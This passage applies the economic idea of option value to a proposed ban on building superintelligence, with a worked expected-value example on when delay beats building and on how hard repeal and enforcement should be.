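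The same argument can favour entrenching a rule that prevents an irreversible outcome. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when the damage would be permanent and people would later learn more about the land's value. They showed that preserving the land has an additional benefit, because people can still develop it later. This benefit to society is the same kind of option value that led a firm to delay its safety tests in an earlier example.

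Suppose superintelligence has a 95 percent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 5 percent chance of a permanent loss of 1,000. Building it now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. Suppose instead that a ban delays the decision for ten years, which reduces the possible gain to 80 but lets researchers find out whether the design is safe. If they always judge correctly and the ban is lifted only for a safe design, waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 80 = 76. Waiting is therefore better, even though building now has a positive expected value.

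This result depends on being able to lift the ban. A permanent ban is worth 0 in this example, which is worse than building now. If politics or a veto might keep the ban in place even after researchers show the design is safe, waiting is better only if the chance of lifting the ban is above 45/76, or about 59 percent. If researchers would catch only half of the dangerous designs, waiting is worth 76 − 25 = 51, and that chance must be above about 88 percent.

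In this example, a permanent ban is better than building now only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 9 percent, where the expected gain and loss are equal. Many disagreements about superintelligence are about whether the chance is that high, or whether 1,000 is a reasonable figure for the loss. People who think extinction would be incomparably worse than any delay will accept a permanent ban at a much lower risk. The example will not persuade someone who thinks a rival would ignore the ban, because waiting would then not keep the option open.

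The option-value argument therefore supports making the superintelligence ban hard to repeal early while keeping a realistic way to lift it later. The parties might require a large majority to repeal it before any safety tests, and a smaller one after evaluators from several countries had endorsed a design. Because their endorsement would make repeal easier, the evaluators would come under pressure, and a state that wanted to race to build superintelligence would try to choose them.

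Enforcing the ban could also close off options. An organisation able to find and stop large training runs anywhere in the world would have considerable power over the global economy, and its members might be reluctant to give it up after the danger had passed. Negotiators could require several states with different interests to approve each use of that power, but any of those states could then block enforcement against a violation.
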